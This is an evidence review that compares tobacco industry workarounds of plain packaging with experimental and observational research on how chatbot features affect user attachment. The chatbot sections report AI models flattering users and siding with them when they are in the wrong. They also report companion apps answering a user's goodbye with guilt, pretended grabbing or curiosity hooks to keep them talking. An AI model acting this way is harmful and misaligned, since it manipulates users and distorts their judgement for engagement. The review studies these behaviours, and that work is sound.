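Tobacco companies mostly obeyed the letter of plain packaging laws but looked for ways to make their products appealing that the laws didn't cover. *Prospective longitudinal study of tobacco company adaptation to standardised packaging* (Evans-Reeves, Hiscock and colleagues, 2019) found that 97% of factory-made cigarettes in the UK complied one month after the final deadline. *The policy implementation playbook* (Matthes, Evans-Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 308 sources on how the industry behaved after tobacco laws passed. Of the 15 that dealt with plain packaging, 12 described ways round the law and none described open defiance.

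These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, not how often companies responded in each way. Compliance has been worse for newer products. Moodie, Hoek and colleagues report in *Plain tobacco packaging* (2022) that many e-liquids in Israel still broke the packaging rules about 18 months after the rules took effect.

### Variant names

When all packs looked alike, companies used names to convey some of what colours and logos had conveyed. Evans-Reeves and colleagues found that 123 of 353 UK variants changed their names between July 2014 and November 2017. The law required 52 of these changes, mostly because new European rules banned words such as "menthol" and "smooth". Companies made the other 71 by choice. For example, the Marlboro variant that had a red chevron on its pack became Marlboro Red.

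Imperial Tobacco explained its new names to shopkeepers in a trade magazine. Full-flavoured cigarettes would become "real" or "original" and be linked to red, smooth ones would become "bright" and be linked to blue, and menthol would become green. British American Tobacco put inserts in packs of Rothmans of London telling smokers that the brand would soon be called Rothmans Blue. Smokers could therefore still choose by colour name after plain packaging removed the colours from packs.

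Australian companies also put colours in product names. *Trends in products and packaging* (Bayly, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Peter Jackson Original became Peter Jackson Original Blue. Companies had already used colours this way in 2005, when "light" and "mild" disappeared from Australian packs and Winfield Extra Mild became Winfield Blue.

Smokers take the colours as a sign of strength or harm. Greenhalgh and Scollo report that the share of Australian smokers who thought brands differed in strength did not fall after plain packaging. Some names are also appealing in themselves. *Youth perceptions of Brand variant names on standardised cigarette packs* cites research in which young people liked names such as Vogue and JPS Legendary Black even on a plain pack.

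### Filters and flavour capsules

Plain packaging rules placed few limits on the cigarette itself, so companies could make it more distinctive. According to *Use of Cigarettes With Flavor-Changing Capsules Among Smokers in the United Kingdom*, British American Tobacco's head of business development said that innovation and the product itself become more important under such laws. The most successful innovation was a small capsule in the filter that smokers crush to release a flavour, usually menthol.

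Menthol cigarettes, including those with capsules, grew from 14% of the UK market in 2014 to 21% in 2018, according to *Roll-Your-Own Tobacco Use Among People Smoking Menthol Cigarettes in Great Britain, 2020-2023*. In Australia, 29% of the 12- to 17-year-olds who had ever smoked had tried a capsule cigarette by 2017, Bayly, Freeman and colleagues report. Capsules first appeared in Japan in 2007 and also spread in countries with branded packs, so plain packaging did not create this trend, and it is unclear how much of their growth was a response to the law.

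In 2015 companies began replacing the ordinary filters in leading Australian brands, including Winfield and Marlboro. Some new filters sat a few millimetres inside the end of the cigarette, and others were firmer to the touch. Australian smokers thought both kinds felt cleaner and less harmful than ordinary filters. One aim of plain packaging was to stop companies from suggesting that some cigarettes were safer, but the new filters gave them another way to do so.

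### Cheaper brands and new pack sizes

Before the UK's minimum of 20 cigarettes per pack took effect, companies launched many cheap products in smaller packs, according to *Changes in roll-your-own tobacco and cigarette sales volume and prices*. Evans-Reeves and colleagues found that half of all new variants were factory-made cigarettes in the two cheapest price classes, compared with 35% of the range in July 2014. Companies also gave cheap brands features they had mostly kept for expensive ones, adding 13 menthol or capsule variants to the cheapest classes and two to the premium and mid-priced classes.

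The UK set no maximum pack size, and some companies sold packs of 23 or 24. Sales of these packs rose from 7 million to a peak of 25 million cigarettes a month in August 2017, only about 1% of the market.

Shortly before plain packaging began in Australia, the budget brands Holiday and Horizon came in packs of 21 or 22 cigarettes for about the price of 20. *Brand portfolio strategies in the Australian tobacco market* (Bayly, Kalitsis and Scollo, 2019) reports that British American Tobacco relaunched Rothmans, previously a premium brand, as one of the cheapest on sale, cutting the price of a pack of 25 by about A$10.

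Tax rises gave companies another reason to sell cheap brands and change pack sizes. Australia's cheapest class of cigarettes emerged after a large tax rise in 2010, before plain packaging began. When tax rose by 12.5% in 2016, Dunhill replaced its packs of 25 with packs of 23, which kept the price of a pack about the same.

### Prices and revenue in the UK

In *Longitudinal evaluation of the impact of standardised packaging and minimum excise tax* (2020), Hiscock, Augustin and colleagues analysed UK shop sales of tobacco over three years. The table gives their estimates in millions of cigarettes a month, counting half a gram of rolling tobacco as one cigarette.

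| Price class | May 2015 | April 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 383 | 224 | −42% |
| Mid-priced | 637 | 324 | −49% |
| Value | 902 | 692 | −23% |
| Cheapest | 409 | 799 | +95% |
| Rolling tobacco | 950 | 1,120 | +18% |
| All | 3,290 | 3,160 | −4% |

Almost all of the shift to the cheapest cigarettes happened before August 2017, much of it before most packs were plain, and then it stopped. In May 2017, when shops had to stop selling the last branded packs, the government also introduced a minimum tax per cigarette, which in effect set a minimum price. The tax is probably a better explanation for the halt than plain packaging.

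Total sales fell by 13.3 million cigarettes a month after both measures were in force, compared with 7.0 million a month before. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.1 million to 12.7 million, so the decline could have sped up only very slightly.

Monthly revenue after tax and inflation fell from £231 million to £198 million, while sales fell by only 4%, so most of the loss came from companies earning less on each cigarette. Companies may find it harder to charge a premium for brands that look alike, which would help explain why they fought the law so hard. But smokers had already begun moving to cheaper brands, and taxes also changed during the period. Hiscock and colleagues could not separate these causes.

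### Old stock and branded tins

Tobacco companies made full use of the year that UK shops were given to sell off branded packs. They produced extra stock before the manufacturing deadline, rewarded shops for selling it and promised to buy back whatever was left. Evans-Reeves and colleagues found that 96% of factory-made cigarettes still came in branded packs six months into the year.

Other governments allowed quite different transition periods. WHO's *Tobacco plain packaging* (2022) lists two months in Australia, about seven months in France and two years for existing brands in Hungary. A long transition delays any benefit and makes it harder to measure, because smokers switch to plain packs at different times.

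During the UK transition, companies sold Marlboro cigarettes and several rolling tobaccos in reusable branded tins. Smokers could refill these from plain packs long after the transition ended, although it is unclear how many did.

Some Australian packs let smokers remove the health warning. In 2016 Imperial Tobacco sold Peter Stuyvesant Originals with a foil lining that slid out of the box as a plain silver pack. British American Tobacco added a zip-lock to its tobacco pouches, so smokers could cut off the flap carrying the warning and still close the pouch.

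### Gaps that later laws closed

Companies also used exempt products to get around the rules. Moodie and colleagues report that when France introduced plain packs and banned capsules in cigarettes, companies launched capsule cigarillos in packs that resembled the old cigarette packs. Some governments have since closed this and other gaps, and others avoided them from the start.

| Company response | Rules that prevent it |
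|---|---|
| Colours and evocative words in names | Australia has banned many of them since July 2025; Uruguay allows only one variant per brand |
| Flavour capsules | Banned in the UK and EU since May 2020 and in Australia since July 2025 |
| Recessed and firm filters | Banned in Australia since July 2025 |
| Packs with extra cigarettes | Australia now allows only packs of 20; New Zealand allows 20 or 25 |
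| Long sale of branded stock | New Zealand and Singapore allowed three months or less |
| Branded cigarillos | Ireland, the Netherlands and several other countries apply plain packaging to all legal tobacco products |

Australia's new rules quickly reduced the number of legal tobacco products. Between March and September 2025, the number of cigarette products fell by 65% and the number of rolling tobacco products by 70%, according to Bayly, Kalitsis and Scollo. Most of the fall came from standardising pack sizes, and the number of cigarette brands did not change. By September no legal cigarette had a capsule, menthol or a novel filter, but companies had been free to use these features for more than twelve years after plain packaging began.

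A law can avoid some of this delay by banning every feature that it does not expressly allow. WHO notes that some countries have such a clause, which leaves companies less room to invent unforeseen promotional features. The clause is easier to write for a cardboard box than for a conversation, because no law could list everything a chatbot may say.

### The industry's forecasts

Tobacco companies argued that packaging does not make people smoke, and also that plain packaging would make them smoke more. Both claims can be true if packaging affects only which brand people choose, and removing the branding leads to price cuts that increase smoking.

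Company documents show that packaging helps sell brands. In 2004 British American Tobacco credited new Dunhill packs with raising sales volumes by 7% in Australia and 20% in Taiwan, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Countering Industry Arguments Against Plain Packaging*. The extra sales could have come from smokers of other brands, so they don't show that attractive packs increase smoking overall.

More Australian smokers chose cheap brands after the law, as the industry had predicted, Greenhalgh and Scollo report. But prices rose even at the cheapest end of the market, and smokers did not report smoking more. In the UK, companies held most prices down until a tax rise, according to *Standardised packaging, minimum excise tax, and RYO focussed tax rise implications*, but there was no lasting fall in prices. Tax rises may therefore have prevented the price competition that the industry predicted,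 and a country that introduced plain packs without raising tobacco taxes might see a different result.

The tobacco industry still disputes the benefits of plain packaging. *Plain in Vain*, Rossel's article in a tobacco trade magazine, cites a study commissioned by British American Tobacco that found no reduction in cigarette consumption in the UK or France. Rossel also claims that Chipty's report for the Australian government ignored a large tax rise, but Chipty's model accounted for tax rises.

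Companies also warned that plain packs would be easy to counterfeit and that illegal tobacco would "spiral out of control". In Australian household surveys, the share of smokers using unbranded loose tobacco was 4.9% in 2010, 3.6% in 2013 and 3.8% in 2016. Official UK estimates of illegal tobacco also changed little around the introduction of plain packs.

Australia has since developed a serious black market in tobacco, and criminal gangs have attacked tobacco shops. This came a decade after plain packaging and after years of steep tax rises. The price of a pack of 25 Winfield rose from A$17.55 in October 2012 to A$29.60 in January 2017. High prices give smokers a strong reason to buy illegal cigarettes, so they are a more likely cause than plain packaging.

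### Flavour bans and near-menthol products

Companies responded to flavour bans by changing the product just enough to stay legal. The EU ban allows menthol in amounts that smokers can't clearly smell or taste, and Japan Tobacco International said it still used such amounts in Denmark. Small amounts can still cool the throat, according to *Illicit purchasing and use of flavour accessories*, a Dutch survey. In the survey, 70% of people who said they still smoked menthol after the ban named a replacement brand sold as non-menthol.

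Matthes and colleagues describe several other methods:

- **Other cooling agents.** Companies used synthetic ingredients that feel like menthol but fall outside the ban.
- **Suggestive names.** Colours such as "blue", or slogans such as "the non-menthol for menthol smokers", hinted at a flavour without naming it. Researchers call some of these names "concept" flavours.
- **Separate flavourings.** Smokers could buy cards, drops or sprays and add the menthol themselves.
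- **Exempt products.** Companies promoted menthol cigarillos and heated tobacco as substitutes.

Companies responded to a ban on gutka, an Indian chewing tobacco, by selling the tobacco and the other ingredients in separate packets for customers to mix. Often they gave the tobacco away free. A chatbot company could do something similar by selling a neutral chatbot and letting users add an affectionate personality from elsewhere.

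These products don't always undo a ban. England's menthol ban exempted cigarillos, but their use among young people, which was already rising, rose more slowly after the ban, according to *Trends in youth use of non-cigarette tobacco products*. *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts* reports that Canada's menthol bans didn't lead to more illegal purchases.

### Recipe changes

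Food companies can avoid some rules by making their products healthier. In Chile, a company can avoid the warnings and marketing restrictions by changing a product's recipe to bring it below set limits. Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of packaged products above at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the law took effect.

Reformulating food to meet Chile's limits helps achieve the law's aim, whereas adding flavour capsules to cigarettes undermines the aim of plain packaging. Plain packaging gave tobacco companies no similar incentive to make their products less harmful, because even a less harmful cigarette would have come in the same pack. A weakness of the Chilean approach is that a company can stop just below a limit, or replace sugar with sweeteners and keep the product equally sweet.

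### Voluntary demarketing

Companies sometimes run campaigns that discourage use of their own products, but these campaigns can also promote the brand. Smith, Cukier and Jernigan (2014) examined alcohol advertisements in US magazines from 2008 to 2010. Most carried a message such as "drink responsibly", but none explained what responsible drinking meant. The study examined only the advertisements' content, so it does not show whether the messages changed how much people drank.

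There is more direct evidence on "Think. Don't Smoke", a Philip Morris campaign aimed at teenagers. Farrelly and colleagues (2002) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 17 and found that those who had seen the campaign viewed the tobacco industry more favourably and were more open to smoking. Teenagers already interested in smoking may have been more likely to remember the advertisements, so the campaign may not have caused these differences. Still, the survey found no sign that it worked. It may have been what Kotler and Levy call ostensible demarketing, in which a company only pretends to discourage customers.

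### Three legal challenges

Before plain packaging began, tobacco companies demanded real-world evidence that it would work. Tobacco Tactics points out that this standard would block any new policy, because no country could go first. Australia defended its law in three cases, and only one depended on evidence about smoking.

JT International and British American Tobacco argued in Australia's High Court that the country's plain packaging law took their trademarks and the space on their packs without fair compensation. The constitution requires such compensation when the government acquires property. The court dismissed the case in August 2012, with one of the seven judges dissenting. The majority accepted that the law severely restricted the companies' use of their trademarks, but held that this was not an acquisition because nobody else had gained any property from it. The court did not need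 evidence that plain packs would reduce smoking, because even a large health benefit would not have given the government any property.

Philip Morris Asia, based in Hong Kong, argued that Australia's plain packaging law had destroyed the value of its Australian investment and breached a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. It had acquired Philip Morris's Australian business in February 2011, ten months after the government announced plain packaging. The tribunal that heard the claim rejected it in December 2015 because it considered this restructuring an abuse of the treaty. The tribunal did not rule on the law itself, so it set no standard of evidence for the law's effect.

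Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras, Indonesia and Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Australia's plain packaging law restricted trade more than necessary and interfered unjustifiably with trademarks. Ukraine later dropped out. A panel rejected the other complaints in 2018, and Honduras and the Dominican Republic lost their appeals in June 2020. According to *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century*, the WTO decided that the law was likely to improve public health and did not restrict trade unfairly.

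The WTO panel examined experiments on the appeal of packs as well as statistical studies of smoking. The complaining countries had to prove that the law did not help, or that a measure less restrictive of trade would achieve as much. They proposed alternatives such as higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, but did not persuade the panel that these could replace plain packaging. The panel also considered the packs together with the larger warnings and Australia's other tobacco policies. Australia could therefore win without showing how much the plain design alone had reduced smoking.

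## Controlled experiments on chatbot features

Researchers can test feature removal almost directly by giving some people a warm chatbot and others a cold one, then comparing how attached the two groups become. The main weakness of these experiments is that they are short. The longest trials of particular features lasted four weeks, and many experiments involve only a single conversation.

### Voice, text and topic

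In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some spoke to a more engaging one. The researchers also asked some people to have personal conversations and others to have non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked.

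The trial measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these, even though both the chatbot and its users behaved differently across conditions. With roughly 330 people for each of the three modes, the trial could have missed small effects but would probably have detected a large one.

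In its own, less clear-cut summary, OpenAI wrote that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. The paper's revised abstract reports no such effect. People decided how much to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them to a condition, so random assignment no longer fully protects a comparison among heavy users against bias.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This correlation attracted more attention than any other result. Heavy use may have harmed these participants, or they may have used the chatbot more because they were already struggling. OpenAI found that people who formed attachments easily in their relationships, or who saw the chatbot as a friend, were more likely to have bad outcomes, and it described these links as "not causal".

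Fang warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one makes people more or less lonely. But it gives some reason to doubt that a rule against engaging voices would reduce dependence within a month.

### A dial for relationship-seeking

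Lawmakers are more concerned with what a chatbot says than with whether it speaks aloud. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship. The behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user.

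A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to work out its reply. The researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking replies:

New activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controls how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. At +1 it is at its warmest, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as its maker intended. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial systems, but researchers can alter its activations. Doing so allows them to change the chatbot's manner in small, even steps, and users can't talk it out of that manner as they sometimes can when researchers rely on written instructions. In a preliminary test with 297 people, relationship-seeking increased steadily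 with λ, while the replies remained almost as coherent.

For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each to one of five doses. Participants talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier chats.

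Because everyone followed the same timetable, the trial tests whether relationship-seeking increases attachment at a given amount of use. A rule might also work by making people use chatbots less, which this design can't test.

The table compares the doses above zero with those below zero, on 100-point scales. Every difference except the one for helpfulness was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking chatbots |
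|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

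The effects on attachment are real but modest. Kirk and colleagues measure attachment mainly by people's sadness at the end of conversations, which they call "separation distress". A six-point rise doesn't show that anyone's attachment became harmful. People found cold chatbots just as helpful as warm ones, which weakens the argument that removing warmth would make chatbots less useful.

### The most attractive dose

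Attachment peaked at +0.5 rather than rising steadily with the dose. At +0.5, people also found the chatbot most engaging and most wanted AI companionship in future. At +1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human.

They also rated 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models were more relationship-seeking, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of about +0.3, not far below the peak.

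The curve matters for how strict a rule should be. A rule that moved an ordinary assistant from +0.3 to below zero should reduce attachment, but one that only toned down an extremely clingy companion, from +1 to +0.5, could increase it by making the companion more pleasant. However, the curve comes from five doses of one model, tested on the general public. People who seek out companion AI may prefer a higher dose, which would put their peak further along the scale.

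### Liking less and wanting more

In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People had tired a little of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones more. A company that tests a new warm personality in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much users will like it a month later.

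Separation distress, by contrast, rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the same time, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Addiction researchers distinguish between "liking" something and "wanting" it, and Kirk and colleagues argue that the two were beginning to diverge.

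They also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 compared with 35.9), which suggests the questionnaire was measuring something real. But participants said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots at similar rates overall, partly because they also did so fairly often with the coldest version. Of those who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 3.5% or fewer at the other doses, so extreme coldness can be unpleasant too, at least at the moment of parting.

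Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. About 23% came to like the chatbot less but want it more, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that giving people a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one increased the share who showed this pattern by about 4 percentage points (one more person in every 23). The increase was about 9 points (one in 11) when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

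These are some of the most useful figures for judging a rule, but the pattern is much milder than what most people would call harmful attachment. It is based on the direction of two trends, so a person whose ratings drifted slightly apart could qualify without having any trouble stopping.

### Memory and personal conversation

Memory of personal matters had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it could use earlier chats and 33.0 when it couldn't. But memory did not make the chatbot more appealing and mostly had no effect on attachment. It did make people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points.

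Warmth may partly substitute for memory. Among people whose chatbot could not access earlier chats, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13 points more personalised than the others. A rule that removed only memory might therefore leave most of users' impression that the chatbot knows them. But a chatbot has little to remember from a month of short chats, and memory could matter more after a year.

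The topic of conversation had larger effects. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance and 6.7 points higher on comfort with sharing personal information than those who discussed policy. Some of the difference in reliance is almost built into the measure, which covers whether people acted on the chatbot's advice or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. People who spend the week debating taxes have less reason to do either. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of personal conversation on dependence, so the two trials do not clearly agree.

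*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) also examined emotional use, but with commercial assistants. The researchers asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for emotional and social purposes for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks. A comparison group of 60 people used AI as they normally would. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions.

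| Outcome | Change with emotional use | Change with normal use | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to AI | +61% | +28% | +33 (+2 to +64) |
| Perceived empathy of AI | +35% | +9% | +26 (+11 to +41) |
| Dependence on AI | +9% | +10% | −1 (−12 to +10) |
| Liking for other people's company | +5% | +2% | +3 (−1 to +7) |

The figures for attachment look large because they are percentages of a low starting score. By the end, 36 of the 89 people in the emotional-use group agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot. One participant cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT and explained, "They helped me feel smart, validated, and like a good person."

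Dependence rose by almost the same amount in both groups, and people encouraged to confide in a chatbot did not become less interested in human company. This supports the distinction between attachment and harmful attachment, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect on dependence. Its questions were also flawed, because the emotional-use group rated a particular chatbot they had talked to every day, while the other group rated AI in general. People may find it easier to feel attached to something specific.

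### Mood, loneliness and wellbeing

If warm chatbots relieve loneliness or improve wellbeing, a rule that removes the warmth could do harm. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after their trial, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (interval −0.05 to +0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to +0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad. So over a month, in the general population, cold chatbots apparently neither deprived people of any lasting benefit nor made them measurably healthier than warm ones did.

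After a conversation, people who had talked to a warm chatbot felt about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than those who had talked to a cold one, but this advantage shrank as the weeks passed.

After a month, participants who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once. Those who had discussed policy had better emotional health than this third group, while those who had discussed personal matters had about the same. This suggests that the personal conversations did no harm, but that people might have gained more by using the time differently. The comparison with the third group was not randomized, though, so other differences could explain the result.

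Other experiments are more favourable to companions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an earlier study in which 314 people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. It reports that such conversations can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas argued that companions could in principle provide these benefits without the harmful features.

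The two sets of results are compatible if the relief is real but short-lived, as the improvement in mood was. The research questions also differ, since the loneliness research concerns whether talking to a companion helps, whereas Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warmer chatbot helps more than a colder one. A cold chatbot that pays attention may also make people feel heard, which fits Luria's view that a companion can offer support without pretending to have feelings.

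A general sample may also hide benefits for a minority. Someone housebound with no one to talk to could gain a good deal from a warm companion without changing the average for 2,028 adults.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the Cheng and Lee who studied vaping) tested sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done. The models approved 49% more often than people did, and sided with the user in 51% of disputes where readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

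The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
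| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | +25% | −10% |

The percentages are the differences between people who received flattering replies and the rest. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Even so, one conversation made people less willing to apologise to someone they knew. If that led to fewer apologies, it could damage human relationships.

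Flattery also increased how likely people said they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a 13% increase in both the live chat and the first experiment with imagined disputes. Participants trusted the flattering version more and thought its answers were better.

The comparison probably exaggerates what a rule against flattery would achieve. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may reflect people's dislike of being told off. A chatbot that listened and gave balanced advice might have kept nearly as many users as the flattering one and might have changed their minds less than the critical one did.

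The paper's title mentions dependence, but the experiments measured only what people said they would do after a single exchange. They show that sycophancy is appealing and that it affects judgement. Whether months of sycophancy create an attachment remains untested.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence on them, which is further reason to doubt that the proposed notices would protect users on their own. A warm, friendly style also made no difference to people's judgement, so a law could make chatbots sound more like machines without reducing the effects of flattery.

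### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied one kind of prompt to return, the messages a companion sends to keep a user from leaving. They had an AI model pose as a user, chat briefly with six popular companion apps and say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did.

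To test whether these replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated out of 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

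| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

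All five replies kept people longer, but none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. The hint at something left to say kept people by making them curious. The more forceful replies made people angry, and many stayed just long enough to object. Others stayed out of politeness, and one person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after 8 p.m. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

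In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic also works on newcomers who have no existing bond with the chatbot.

Needy and coercive replies may eventually disappear without a law, because they make people want to abandon the app. People rated a hint meant to arouse their curiosity as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them any more likely to say they would leave, so companies have good reason to keep using it. De Freitas told Karpas that regulators may want to define which of these less noticeable tactics are acceptable.

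Banning manipulative farewells would deprive users of very little, since they did not enjoy the extra time. The benefit is uncertain because the experiments measured extra time in a single conversation and did not follow anyone long enough to see whether longer conversations lead to attachment. Most participants also had no history with Jessie. Appeals to guilt had no detectable effect on them, but could well affect someone who has confided in the same companion for two years.

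### Human-like design in different countries

Much of this evidence comes from Britain and the United States and may not apply elsewhere. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, made a chatbot more human-like and tested it in several countries. People in all of them attributed more human qualities to it, but a design that increased trust and engagement in one country could reduce them in another. A rule against human-like cues might therefore reduce appeal in some places and increase it in others.

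In the British trial, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot also made participants 11 points more likely to say that AI seems conscious and 5 points more likely to believe that it is. A single conversation did not have this effect on the belief that AI is conscious. If people who think a chatbot can suffer are more reluctant to leave it, as Knox and colleagues suggest, human-like cues could also strengthen attachment over time by changing these beliefs.

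Commercial companions also combine many features. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps and found that all had highly human-like designs and many manipulative features, often alongside levels and other game elements. Removing one feature from such an app could have less effect than removing it from a plain experimental chatbot, because the other features would remain.

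### Which features have causal evidence

The table compares the features by how long the experiments lasted and what they changed.

| Feature | Longest experiment | Effects | No clear effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking behaviour | 4 weeks | More separation distress, reliance and desire for AI companionship | Emotional and social health |
| Memory of earlier chats | 4 weeks | Chatbot seems slightly more like a friend | Appeal, wellbeing and most measures of attachment |
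| Voice instead of text | 4 weeks | None found | Loneliness, contact with people, dependence, problematic use |
| Sycophancy | One conversation | More certainty of being right, less willingness to make amends, more intention to return | Attachment not measured |
| Manipulative farewells | One conversation | Users stay 26 to 82 seconds longer | Enjoyment |

Relationship-seeking behaviour is the only one of these features with good evidence of an effect on attachment itself. That makes simulated feelings and claims of lived experience better targets for regulation than memory or voice. However, Kirk and colleagues changed all the relationship-seeking behaviours together, so they can't say which mattered most. A law that banned claims of feelings but allowed humour and personal interest might remove most of the effect or hardly any of it.

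## Observing companion users, and what happened when features were removed

Most experiments on chatbot features gave people an unfamiliar chatbot and followed them for a month at most. Observational studies cover people who chose a chatbot themselves and may have used it for years, but they differ from people who don't choose one. When a company suddenly removes a feature, it changes the chatbot for everyone at once, which avoids part of this problem.

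### Emotional use is concentrated in a small group

OpenAI has usage records that outside researchers lack. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, so that no person had to read them. The classifiers look for emotional cues, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

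Even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Most users' behaviour changed little over the three-month study, though small groups became more emotional or less so. A rule on chatbot features could therefore greatly help the most emotional users while hardly changing the average, much as a fall in youth smoking hardly shows in national figures at first.

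The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Power users also reported slightly more distress when its voice or personality changed. People who called it a friend triggered the classifiers more often, so the classifiers seem to detect something about the relationship. But they don't show whether the relationship is harmful, because someone who talks through a bereavement and feels better also uses emotional language.

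### Why loneliness confounds the correlations

Phang and colleagues' findings show how observation can mislead. In ordinary use, most classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But when the accompanying trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, there was no clear difference of this kind. People who want emotional contact probably choose to talk aloud, rather than being drawn into emotional conversations by voice.

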